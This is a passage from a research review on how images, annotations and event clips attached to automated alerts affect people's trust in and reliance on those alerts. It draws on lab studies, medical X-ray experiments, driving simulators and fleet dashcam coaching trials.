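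Perceived predictive value had a correlation of 0.65 with the share of alarms that people answered, compared with 0.35 for trust. Squaring these correlations shows that perceived predictive value alone could account for about 42% of the variation in responses, and trust alone for about 12%. Participants overestimated the predictive value of the worst alarms and underestimated that of the best, but their estimates still predicted behaviour much better than trust did.

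Trust ratings were lowest when half the alarms were true and higher when the predictive value was either better or worse. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that participants were largely rating how predictable the alarms were. Someone who knows that nine alarms in ten are false can be confident that the next one is false, and ignore it. Participants could therefore report high trust in the alarms while rarely complying with them.

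Other evidence suggests that trust matters more. In the 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, people who trusted an aid more also followed it more, and they could see the picture throughout. This fits Wiczorek and Manzey's suggestion that trust may matter less when operators cannot compare alarms with raw data and so never learn how the system works, but the two experiments differed in many other ways. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, which reports an experiment with 88 people on a simulated flight task, proposes that trust mediates behaviour only when operators have a clear choice and face some risk, and a student who stands to lose two points faces very little risk.

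A study that measures only trust cannot show how event clips affect decisions. Researchers could learn more by asking supervisors how many of the last hundred alerts were true and comparing their answers with the actual number.

### The different effects of false alarms and misses

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ran an unusually strong test of the theory that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half the trials, the gauge left its safe range and the students had to press a key.

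One group had no help, and each of the other three heard spoken alerts from a different automated aid. The perfect aid made no errors. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

| | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value of alerts | 100% | 56% | 100% |
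| Time to respond to a true alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| True alerts accepted | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alerts accepted | none given | 35% | none given |
| Correct silences accepted | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Misses accepted as safe | none occurred | none occurred | 5% |

False alarms slowed compliance: students still accepted most true alerts but took about four times as long as those with a perfect aid, probably because they read the gauge first. They were also slower than the unaided group, who took 0.91 seconds. Misses did not reduce compliance but did reduce reliance, as students with the miss-prone aid more often reported a failure when the aid was correctly silent.

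Students also accepted 35% of false alerts even though the gauge on the screen showed evidence against them. Reading the gauge required mental calculation, so people may also accept false alerts when other evidence is available but hard to read, such as a dark or blurred clip. The experiment had no group that heard the alerts without a gauge, so it cannot show how many false alerts the gauge helped people reject.

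Even during quiet periods, students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at tracking than students with the perfect aid, which the theory did not predict. This suggests that they were still watching the gauge, although the aid never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert came. Dixon and colleagues propose that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may damage trust in the whole system, or that students may have been reading the gauge in advance to prepare for the next alert. This aid gave an alert in 72 of 80 trials, so preparing would have made sense.

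Later experiments have not settled whether false alarms generally reduce reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no sign of a reduction in their first experiment, where students relied on the green light almost completely whether 90% or 50% of the red lights were false. The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments tracked better with the alarm-prone setting, but they had only 16 false alarms in 80 events. Dixon and colleagues' aid gave twice as many false alarms, but each of their groups had only about eight people.

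Misses can have a surprisingly large effect when people can check. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students almost never checked green lights that were right 98% of the time, but checked about 40% of those that were right 93% of the time. When they had a third task to do, they checked only about 9% of the less accurate green lights.

### False warnings while driving

Unlike the students at the simulated plant, drivers can usually see for themselves whether there is danger. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 people aged 19 to 85 drove along a simulated motorway for about half an hour. They received three alerts to make way for an emergency vehicle, each about 18 seconds before it was due to pass. The first alert was false for half of the drivers, and the second was false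 for the other half. The researchers measured how many seconds each driver delayed the emergency vehicle by being in its way.

A single false alert made drivers delay emergency vehicles much longer. Drivers whose first alert was true delayed the vehicle by an average of 1.6 seconds, while those who had already had a false alert delayed the vehicle in their first true alert by 8.5 seconds. By the last alert, when every driver had experienced one true and one false alert, the averages were 3.6 and 4.0 seconds and no longer differed significantly.

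This looks like a cry-wolf effect that one true alert can largely reverse, though three alerts are too few to show the effect of months of errors. The slower drivers may have been cross-checking the alert rather than dismissing it. The simulator displayed side mirrors, so they could have waited until they saw the vehicle.

Half the drivers heard the alert and half read the same words on the instrument panel. Those who heard it caused less delay (3.4 seconds compared with 5.4). This experiment compares two ways of getting a driver's attention. It doesn't test whether visual evidence helps, because the visual alert was only text and didn't show the approaching vehicle.

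Results from warnings played over real dashcam footage fit the cry-wolf account less well. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed licensed drivers clips lasting one to five seconds. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers reported as quickly as possible whether it was on the left or right. Sometimes three beeps warned of the hazard, starting between half a second before it appeared and a tenth of a second after.

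The beeps helped at every timing, even when they came late. The earliest beeps sped up responses by about 0.4 seconds but lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. There were no false alarms, so a driver who heard a beep could safely start choosing a side.

For the second experiment, Song and Wolfe recruited 48 other drivers and removed the hazard from half the clips. The beeps had a predictive value of 80% for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without beeps, and a further statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that the beeps had no effect. On a simple cry-wolf account, the group with the 80% beeps should have benefited more, since the students at the simulated plant had answered nearly every alarm at a predictive value of 70%.

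A likely reason is that the drivers could see the road and hardly needed a warning. They located about 93% of the hazards correctly, which left little room for improvement, and Song and Wolfe note that a distracted driver might have more to gain. False alarms may also not be the only reason the benefit vanished, because hazards appeared in every clip in the first experiment but in only half the clips in the second. Drivers saw the footage with and without the beeps, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a warning to a visible scene and can't show how adding a picture to a warning would affect drivers.

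Several older simulator studies that Song and Wolfe review fit the cry-wolf account even less. In some, warnings with false-alarm rates above 20% still made drivers brake sooner than with no warning. Others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In a 2019 experiment by Fu and colleagues, drivers with an oversensitive system learned not to depend on it, so they coped better when it missed a danger than drivers whose system had been perfect until then.

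One possible explanation is the number of false alarms. Some of the simulator studies gave each driver eight or fewer, while Song and Wolfe's drivers heard at least 20 in a session. A professional driver could hear far more in a month from the kind of detector described earlier, in which most alerts are false. However, the simulator studies cannot establish a safe number of false alarms, because they also differed from Song and Wolfe's experiment in the task and in how often danger occurred.

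Drivers may also forgive an alarm if they can see why it sounded. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguished false alarms, which sound at random, from unnecessary alarms, which have an understandable cause even though no danger follows. An unnecessary alarm might sound when a car ahead brakes and then turns off the road. According to Song and Wolfe, unnecessary alarms reduce compliance less than false alarms do, and drivers rate systems that produce unnecessary alarms more favourably.

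An event clip might have a similar effect if it showed a driver that the "phone" was a dark wallet held to the ear. The driver might then keep responding to phone alerts instead of dismissing the system as unreliable, even though the clip had not made the detector more accurate. How often the driver holds a wallet that way would determine whether this continued trust is well calibrated or misplaced.

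## Experiments that show images with a warning

Few experiments give one group an alert with an image and another group the same alert without one. Most show everyone the image and vary something else, such as how much detail the scene contains or whether the system has marked what it detected. Their results are still relevant to event clips if they report responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

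### Realistic scenes and unclear ones

In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) had 16 military personnel search simulated terrain for camouflaged targets. Half steered a simulated drone over the terrain, and the other half watched its flight. For some targets, a cue showed them where to look, and it was right either 100% or 75% of the time. The terrain had two levels of detail.

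The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Attention narrowed less when the cues were sometimes wrong.

The published accounts seem to conflict on realism. The 2001 journal article on the experiment concluded that more realistic imagery increased reliance on the cues when they were reliable. In her doctoral thesis, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that realism had no direct effect on trust and attributed its influence to the targets being harder to see in the more detailed scene. The accounts probably describe the same 16 people, so they should count as one experiment.

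Both conclusions can be true, because people can rely on a cue more without trusting it more. Someone who can't make out a vehicle among detailed foliage has more to gain from following the cue. The reported increase was also for reliable cues, which people were right to follow, so it isn't evidence of overtrust. Everyone saw the terrain, and "realism" meant more clutter around the target, not a clearer view of it. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect adding a video to an alert to make people believe the alert.

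A larger experiment supports the idea that people rely more on a system when the image is hard to see. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, Spain (2009) asked 115 people to find hidden military targets in simulated radar images. An imperfect aid, described in the instructions as an expert or a novice, gave its verdict with a stated confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%. This information influenced trust and compliance most when the image was poor. People also reported more targets that weren't there when the stated confidence was higher or the aid was labelled an expert.

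A clip from a dark cab is a supervisor's equivalent of a poor radar image, and Samsara's distraction detection is also less accurate in dark cabs. Supervisors may therefore defer to the software most when it is least reliable. Everyone in Spain's experiment had an image, so it shows the effect of image quality but not the effect of having an image at all.

### An arrow or a picture to compare

A cue can also mislead people because it is so easy to follow. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 56 students to find one of 48 toy-brick models around a room. Each student studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched while wearing a headset that overlays graphics on the real scene. In different rounds, the headset showed an arrow pointing to the target, a small map of its position, the target's picture, or no cue.

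For half the students, the cue was wrong in one trial in six. In those trials, a lookalike that differed in two features, such as colour and shape, replaced the target, and the arrow and the map directed students to it. The correct response was to report that the target was absent.

When the cue was right, students chose correctly 89% of the time with the arrow, 80% with the picture, and about 65% with no cue. When the cue was wrong, they chose correctly 13% of the time with the arrow, about as often with the map, and 43% of the time with the picture. (The paper also gives 57% for the picture, which appears to be the error rate.) Students were more likely to follow the arrow than the picture, whether the cue was right or wrong, although the instructions had warned them not to rely fully on the cues.

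The arrow was still slightly better overall when one cue in six was wrong, at about 76% correct compared with 74% for the picture. If accuracy on right and wrong cues stayed the same, the picture would become the better aid once more than 23% of cues were wrong. A truck camera's false alarms could easily exceed that share, although people who saw that many errors would probably follow the arrow less.

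Warden and colleagues also review an experiment in which soldiers used cues that were 85% reliable. An arrow in a headset helped them more than a handheld display when the cue was right and harmed them more when it was wrong.

These results do not prove that a picture protects people from false alerts. The picture gave students something to compare with the objects in the room, but unlike the arrow, it also did not show them where to look. The picture was never false, because it showed the real target even in the trials where that target was missing. No student had the arrow and the picture together, which would have been closer to a marked event clip. Students also took longer with the picture than with no cue.

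### Marks on medical images

Chest X-rays offer a closer parallel to event clips because the reader sees the same image the software analysed. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 222 physicians read X-rays that came with written findings and a diagnosis. Some X-rays also had an annotation showing where the condition was.

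Accuracy with annotations was 5.7% higher among physicians who were not radiologists and 3.4% higher among radiologists, though the difference for radiologists could be due to chance. The non-radiologists also rated the annotated advice about a quarter of a point better on a seven-point scale, but neither group became noticeably more confident in its diagnoses.

This experiment isolates the effect of adding a mark to an image that everyone can see. But all the advice was correct, so a physician who accepted it all without looking would have got every case right. The annotations may have helped physicians check the advice or encouraged them to accept it unchecked.

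In another experiment, 220 US physicians each read eight X-rays in 2022. They first viewed each image without a diagnosis, then saw one from a simulated AI system. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong. One group saw boxes marking the regions the diagnosis was based on, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

| | Boxes on the X-ray | Comparison X-ray |
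|---|---|---|
| Physicians correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the small difference in accuracy could have been due to chance, and the experiment had too few such cases to detect a modest harm.

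The researchers also calculated "simple trust", which measures how quickly physicians agreed with the advice. Boxes increased it for both right and wrong advice, which the researchers interpreted as reliance without verification. However, the measure rises when people agree faster, even if they don't agree more often, so the increase for wrong advice doesn't show that boxes caused many more wrong diagnoses.

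The boxes had no significant effect on physicians' confidence or on how useful they rated the advice, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour. When the advice was correct, the boxes helped non-radiologists only if the AI system displayed high confidence, and radiologists only if it displayed low confidence.

Most of the wrong advice named the wrong condition. The closest case to a false alarm, such as a camera reporting a phone that isn't there, was a healthy X-ray that the simulated system diagnosed as pneumonia. Six of 28 physicians shown boxes correctly called it normal, compared with 11 of 28 shown a comparison image. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it cannot show how many of the errors the advice caused.

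Other evidence suggests that marks can reduce false positives. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the help of AI. Those who also saw heat maps of the areas on which the AI based its assessment had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, versus 79.1% for those who did not. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased images that the reader identifies and the share of healthy images that the reader clears.

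Both groups identified 90.4% of the diseased images, so the improvement must have come from the healthy ones. The averages imply that radiologists correctly identified about 77% of healthy images as healthy with heat maps and 68% without. They may have rejected more of the AI's false positives, or accepted more of its correct advice that an image was healthy. The averages fit either explanation, but they are evidence against the idea that marking an image simply makes people report more disease.

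Interviews about AI for cancer scans suggest why the effect varies. According to *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, marks on the image raised radiologists' confidence in the system when the marks matched what the radiologist had seen, and lowered it when the marks revealed an error. A radiologist who has already formed a view of the scan can use the marks to check the software.

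Surveys of trust are less useful because higher trust is an improvement only if clinicians previously trusted the system too little. In the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024), four of seven medical imaging studies linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive.

### What drivers think a car can see

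Some cars have a screen that shows the vehicles and lane markings they have detected. This could correct the assumption that software detects everything a person can see. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, tested that assumption in a survey of 100 US car owners.

Participants saw photographs of an ordinary stop sign and a clean road, along with altered versions that attackers could use to fool a self-driving car. The altered sign had a disruptive pattern on it, and the altered road had a dirty patch. In a simulation, the patch made a car swerve into an oncoming truck. Participants rated how well they and an AI system would recognise the sign or the lane lines.

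Participants rated the AI system lower than themselves, but their average rating for it on the altered images was above the midpoint of the scale. They overestimated it most on the dirty road. To a person, the patch there looks like ordinary dirt or damp, and nothing suggests that it would send a car into the wrong lane.

The survey did not include a display of what the car had detected, so it cannot show whether one would help. But it suggests that unedited images can give people a false idea of how often a system misses danger. A supervisor who sees a pedestrian clearly in footage may assume that the camera would have detected the pedestrian too. A live display with a box around every detected object could correct this, because an undetected pedestrian would appear without a box.

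### Explanation screens for alerts

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested what happens when people can examine the reasons for an alert. They gave 57 people who had experience of AI a set of 20 verdicts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. Fourteen of the verdicts were right and six were wrong.

One group saw only the verdicts. A second had a dashboard with charts of the measurements that had influenced each verdict, and could test how different measurements would have changed it. A third could ask a chatbot about the same material. The researchers recorded participants' decisions before and after they used the interface.

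| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the software's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both interfaces made people rely more on the software's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy still rose, partly because the software was right on 70% of the alerts. Based on the last two rows, the dashboard would improve decisions only if the software was right on more than about 65% of the alerts where it and the person initially disagreed and one of them was right. For the chatbot, the threshold is about 78%. These estimates assume that people would behave the same way with a less accurate system.

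People trusted the two interfaces almost equally, rating the dashboard 4.20 and the chatbot 4.23, even though those with the chatbot abandoned correct judgements more often. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers were easier to accept without inspecting the data. Neither interface used photographs. The group shown only the verdict had neither an explanation nor the underlying data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing evidence from the effect of having the system explain it.

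*VArify (2026)* cites research in which experts in knowledge graphs (diagrams of facts and the links between them) trusted wrong AI answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking visualisations.

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, came closer to a supervisor's work by using video. Fifty-six engineering students watched seven clips of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then saw an answer they believed came from an AI system, while the video stayed on screen. Half also saw an editable diagram of the objects and actions in the clip.

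After each answer, the students chose what they would do with a similar task in future. They said they would use the AI but check its work in 59% of cases, reject its help in 29% and delegate fully in 12%. The estimated odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were 81 times as high among those who saw the diagram, with a 95% confidence interval from 21 to 313.

That estimate is too uncertain to reliably show the size of the effect. The groups were small and uneven, and the researchers did not assign people purely at random. Of the 13 students in the groups that received deliberately wrong answers, ten had the diagram. The results also concern intentions and do not compare the diagram's effect on reliance on right and wrong answers. Chiatti and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory, but it raises the possibility that a diagram of the system's interpretation makes people less inclined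 to check a video they can still see.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 UK adults evaluated 15 AI assessments of skin images. Each image came with a melanoma score, a reliability score for the assessment, and a heat map of the areas that influenced the assessment. Participants' trust did not become better calibrated as they saw more cases, so practice does not necessarily correct misplaced trust.

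Participants did not find out which assessments were correct, so they had little to learn from, and the same is true of supervisors who never find out what really happened. A demonstration before the task did help. It showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer. This improved calibration when people judged individual cases, but not their general trust in the system. Everyone saw the heat maps, so the experiment cannot show whether the maps helped or harmed.

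### Photographs that prove nothing

The most direct test of the theory that pictures persuade people comes from outside research on alerts. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2012), people saw the names of celebrities and quickly judged a claim about each one, which was that the celebrity was alive for some participants and dead for others. Some names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, which was no evidence of whether the celebrity was alive.

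When the name was unfamiliar, people were more likely to believe the claim if they saw a photograph, whether the claim was that the person was alive or dead. Newman and colleagues call this feeling of truth "truthiness", a term from the comedian Stephen Colbert. The effect also appeared with trivia, as people were more likely to believe that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches if they saw a photograph of macadamias in a bowl. The Jury Expert's *the truthiness of visual evidence* (2013) describes research in which the effect lasted for up to two days.

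The effect also occurred with short verbal descriptions of the celebrities instead of pictures, according to the British Psychological Society (BPS) summary of the experiments. The researchers speculated that related details, in words or images, help people generate "pseudo evidence" for a claim. If so, a written description of an event could make an alert more believable, much as a photograph could.

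Several experiments have replicated the effect, including some in Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*. But the effect is small, with an average of 0.23 standard deviations cited in Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating with a photograph would be higher than about 59% of ratings without one.

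The researchers' own experiments found no effect of pictures on belief. In the first, 87 students rated 60 statements about matters such as health and politics, some shown with a related picture. Naming a credible source did make the statements more believable, as did repeating them in later experiments. The researchers planned samples large enough to detect a moderate effect, roughly twice the average in earlier research, so they could have missed a small one. Early research also suggested that brain images made scientific arguments more convincing, but a large replication found little or no such effect.

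Nadarevic and colleagues also describe three limits on the effect, all of which matter for event clips:

- The picture must relate to the claim. A clip of the driver would meet this condition even if it did not show what the driver was holding.
- One set of experiments found the effect for positive claims but not for negative ones. An alert usually accuses a driver of doing something wrong, so a picture might do less to make it believable.
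- People must judge some claims with pictures and others without. The effect may therefore be weak for a supervisor who receives a clip with every alert, and stronger if only some alerts have one.

None of these experiments included an alert, and their photographs didn't help show whether the claim was true. The results therefore apply more to a stock image or an uninformative still of the driver than to a clip in which the phone is visible. They are some evidence that an uninformative image could make a false alert slightly more believable, but not that useful footage does more harm than good.

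### Unedited images and annotations

An unedited clip lets a supervisor examine evidence the software may have misinterpreted. An annotation adds the software's interpretation. If a camera draws a box with every alert, including false ones, the presence of a box doesn't change the probability that the alert is correct. An alert with a predictive value of 30% still has a 30% chance of being correct. The marked object's appearance can change that probability, raising it if the object looks like a phone and lowering it if it plainly isn't one.

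The X-ray experiments measured the effect of adding marks to an image that readers already had. They did not test the effect of the image itself. To separate the two effects for event clips, researchers would need to compare an alert alone, an alert with an unedited clip and an alert with an annotated clip, using both true and false alerts.

Access to an unedited image also does not guarantee that people can check it. The 220 physicians had to open each X-ray before they saw the advice, but they did not have to record their own diagnosis first. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of their diagnoses were wrong. Students in the simulated chemical plant did far better with their heat image, but it plainly showed whether a container was faulty, whereas an X-ray takes skill to interpret. A daytime clip of a phone in a driver's hand may be as easy to check as the heat image, but a clip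 of half-closed eyes in a dark cab may be harder to interpret, like the X-ray.

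## Fleet trials of warning lights and video coaching

In a laboratory, researchers can vary only the picture, but an employer who installs cameras usually changes several things at once. Drivers get a warning light, supervisors get event clips, and they start meeting to discuss the clips. Fleet trials can show whether this combination changes driving over months, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of the video alone.

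### Lights and coaching at 20 sites

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) led a trial at two companies from April 2012 to July 2014. One company's technicians drove pickup trucks to oil and gas operations, and the other's drivers used refrigerated trucks to deliver goods to convenience stores. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for 20 sites, 315 vehicles and 625 drivers.

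Each vehicle had a recorder with one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. When the vehicle braked, cornered or swerved hard, a motion sensor triggered the recorder, which saved the 15 seconds before and after. A small light near the mirror stayed green during smooth driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. It made no sound, and supervisors received no record of it.

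In the coaching periods, supervisors could also log in to the vendor's website, where each clip had a severity score from 0 to 4 and a list of the risky behaviours the vendor's staff had seen in it. A score of 3 or 4 meant one serious behaviour, such as texting, or several lesser ones. Supervisors aimed to meet privately each week with every driver who had a clip scored 3 or 4, to watch it and discuss safer habits.

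The sites formed three groups, which went through four periods:

| Period | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No individual feedback | No individual feedback | No individual feedback |
| 2 | Lights | Lights and coaching | No individual feedback |
| 3 | Lights and coaching | Lights | No individual feedback |
| 4 | No individual feedback | No individual feedback | No individual feedback |

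Every site also displayed a weekly graph of its drivers' combined record throughout the trial, so even the control group received some feedback. Supervisors mostly did the coaching they had agreed to. Of the 292 drivers who triggered at least one severe clip in a coaching period, 258 had at least one recorded coaching session, although one site coached only 52% of its drivers.

### Measuring risky driving with a fixed trigger

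Counting clips would have been misleading, because a driver who learns to brake gently triggers fewer recordings. The number of clips that show texting can therefore fall even if the driver texts as much as before. In its commercial service, the vendor adjusts the trigger's sensitivity to keep clips coming in, which makes it hard to compare one period with another.

Bell and colleagues therefore had the vendor add a second trigger for research. Its threshold stayed constant throughout the trial and was more sensitive than the commercial one (0.236 g, or about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, for hard braking in a medium-duty truck). Each day the system randomly selected one clip per vehicle from those recorded by this trigger. The main outcome was the share of selected clips that scored 3 or 4. Supervisors coached from the ordinary clips, so their choice of clips did not affect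 the measure.

This produced 73,099 clips, of which 59,718 were usable. Of the usable clips, 55% showed no risky behaviour and only about 8% scored 3 or 4. Many clips were harmless because the trigger detected movement rather than danger, and a careful driver may brake firmly enough at a traffic light to set it off. The 55% figure is not the false-alarm share of the product that fleets bought, which had a less sensitive trigger.

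Sampling one clip a day can also hide improvement. If a driver went from ten harsh manoeuvres a day to two, the system would still take one clip. Since the light flashed for harsh manoeuvres, it may have helped more than the trial could detect.

### The effect of coaching

| Group and period | Clips scored 3 or 4 | Usable clips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2, before feedback | 628 | 5,981 | 10.5% |
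| Group 1, lights before coaching | 677 | 8,978 | 7.5% |
| Groups 1 and 2, lights and coaching | 1,024 | 17,059 | 6.0% |
| Group 2, lights after coaching | 501 | 7,439 | 6.7% |
| Groups 1 and 2, after feedback ended | 305 | 6,416 | 4.8% |
| Control, period 1 | 292 | 2,321 | 12.6% |
| Control, periods 2 and 3 | 1,006 | 10,237 | 9.8% |
| Control, period 4 | 137 | 1,287 | 10.6% |

Bell and colleagues compared the groups' odds of a severe clip, meaning the number of severe clips divided by the number of other clips. In Groups 1 and 2, the odds were 628 to 5,353, or 0.117, before feedback and fell to 0.064 during coaching, which is 54% of the starting level. The control group's odds fell to 76% of their starting level without coaching. Dividing 0.54 by 0.76 gives an odds ratio of about 0.72, and a ratio below 1 means that the coached drivers improved more than the control group.

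The published odds ratio is lower than the one from the raw counts, at 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82). It comes from a model that accounts for repeated clips from the same vehicle. The model included only group and period, so the difference probably reflects how it weighted the groups, periods and vehicles. Both figures favour coaching, but the raw counts suggest a smaller benefit. If the odds of a severe clip in Groups 1 and 2 had fallen only as much as in the control group, about 8.2% of their clips would have been severe during coaching, compared with the actual 6.0%.

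For lights alone, the published odds ratio relative to the control group was 0.86, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.43. The data therefore fit anything from about a halving of the odds to a 43% increase. NIOSH's *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*, a summary for employers, overstates this result by reporting no decline in risky driving with lights alone. The share of severe clips was lower with lights than before feedback, but the control group also improved. A direct comparison favoured coaching plus lights over lights alone, with a ratio of 0.61 and an interval from 0.43 to 0.86.

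The light was also at a disadvantage because it responded only to the vehicle's movement, so it could not warn drivers about unfastened seat belts, phone use or other distractions. These made up 47% of the behaviours that the vendor's staff identified in severe clips. Some current cameras can warn drivers about them, so the weak result for lights may not apply to those cameras.

The seat-belt results fit this explanation. During coaching, the share of clips with someone unbelted fell from 21% to 14% in Groups 1 and 2, while it rose from 31% to 40% in the control group. The published odds ratio was 0.18 (interval 0.08 to 0.41) for the coaching period and 0.66 (interval 0.30 to 1.45) for lights alone.

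After feedback ended, the coached groups still had fewer severe clips than the control group, relative to each group's starting level. The published ratio for this period was 0.27, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60, while the raw counts give 0.51. The follow-up lasted about three months, according to NIOSH. Drivers may have formed better habits, but the cameras were still recording and some drivers may have expected coaching to resume. The advantage in seat-belt use was no longer clear, mainly because the control group improved while the coached groups' unbelted share stayed at about 15%.

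Bell and colleagues also expected lights to work better once drivers had watched clips of themselves. This was the closest the trial came to testing whether visual evidence changes how drivers respond to an in-cab alert. The share of severe clips was slightly lower when lights followed coaching (6.7%) than when they came first (7.5%), but the share of unbelted clips was higher (25% compared with 19%). These figures come from different groups of drivers at different times, and a formal test showed no clear effect of order.

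Several weaknesses in the design make all these results less certain:

- Bell and colleagues randomly assigned the 13 oil and gas sites to groups but not the seven trucking sites. The control group had only five sites, so one unusual manager could have influenced its results.
- The vendor both supplied the system and decided which clips were severe. NIOSH's researchers did not code the videos, to protect drivers' privacy.
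- Bell and colleagues excluded 16% of clips because something blocked a camera's view or the camera was out of position. If coached drivers blocked their cameras more often, the remaining clips would make coaching look too effective.
- The vendor did not score collisions, so the trial measured risky behaviour but not crashes.

### Two carriers without a control group

An earlier study, *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010), reported reductions of similar or greater size but had a weaker design. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute conducted it for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck and bus safety in the US. Fifty trucks at each of two carriers received DriveCam recorders. For the first four weeks, the warning light was off and managers could not see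 the clips. For the next 13 weeks, the light was on and managers could use the clips to coach drivers.

Safety-related events per 10,000 miles fell from 1.9 to 1.2 at Carrier A, a long-haul company, and from 4.0 to 1.9 at Carrier B, which made shorter deliveries. The analysis covered 36 drivers at Carrier A and 41 at Carrier B. The reduction at Carrier B was 52.2%. For Carrier A, the report gives both 38.1% and 37%. *Evaluation of an Onboard Safety Monitoring Device in Commercial Vehicle Operations*, by Hickman, Hanowski and Ajayi, gives 37%, and the rounded rates also work out at about 37%, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

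The statistical tests are a bigger concern. The published p-values of just under 0.05 for Carrier A and 0.03 for Carrier B match one-sided tests, which can detect only a reduction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.10 and 0.07, so neither would meet the usual 0.05 threshold. Hickman and colleagues also describe both effects as small relative to the variation between drivers.

Hickman and Hanowski had no control group, so a change in weather, routes or workload could have contributed to the falls in triggered events. Bell and colleagues did have one, and its share of severe clips fell by 22%, compared with 43% in the coached groups. Hickman and Hanowski's drivers could also have reduced their triggered events by braking more gently while still using a phone.

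### Whether coaching needed the video

Federal guidance states that coaching without video was insufficient. The claim comes from an extra analysis of Carrier A in the 2010 report, but that analysis gives it little support.

Hickman and Hanowski divided Carrier A's drivers into 13 whose managers had coached them with a video clip and 23 others. The second group included both drivers coached without a clip and drivers who had not been coached, so the analysis did not isolate coaching without video.

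| Drivers at Carrier A | Events per 10,000 miles before | Events per 10,000 miles after | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached with a clip (13) | 1.65 | 0.95 | 42% | 0.027 |
| All others (23) | 2.11 | 1.39 | 34% | 0.136 |

Only the first reduction was statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that the two differed. In absolute terms they were almost identical, at 0.70 and 0.72 events per 10,000 miles. The report calls the comparison "flawed" in its discussion of Carrier B.

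At Carrier A, the rate of severe events fell by about three quarters among drivers coached with clips and rose slightly among the others. Neither change was statistically significant, and there were only 16 severe events in the entire study. The coached drivers had also started with a rate ten times as high as the others', and drivers who have had an unusually bad month often do better afterwards even if nobody intervenes.

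Carrier B's results cast doubt on whether the video was essential. In questionnaires about 14 coaching sessions there, drivers reported watching a clip in only one, compared with eight of ten at Carrier A. Carrier B's feedback usually consisted of a text message to all participating drivers, such as a reminder to wear a seat belt. Yet its events fell by more than Carrier A's, perhaps partly because it had more room to improve.

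Blocked cameras may explain part of that fall. Carrier B's recorders captured 278 events in which the driver-facing camera was blocked by the driver, all but two of them after managers gained access to the clips. Carrier A had ten such events. FMCSA attributes the difference partly to poor relations between Carrier B's drivers and a new safety manager. A blocked camera could not record a phone or an unfastened seat belt, so drivers' behavior in the cab may have been less safe than the figures suggest. The road-facing camera could still record tailgating.

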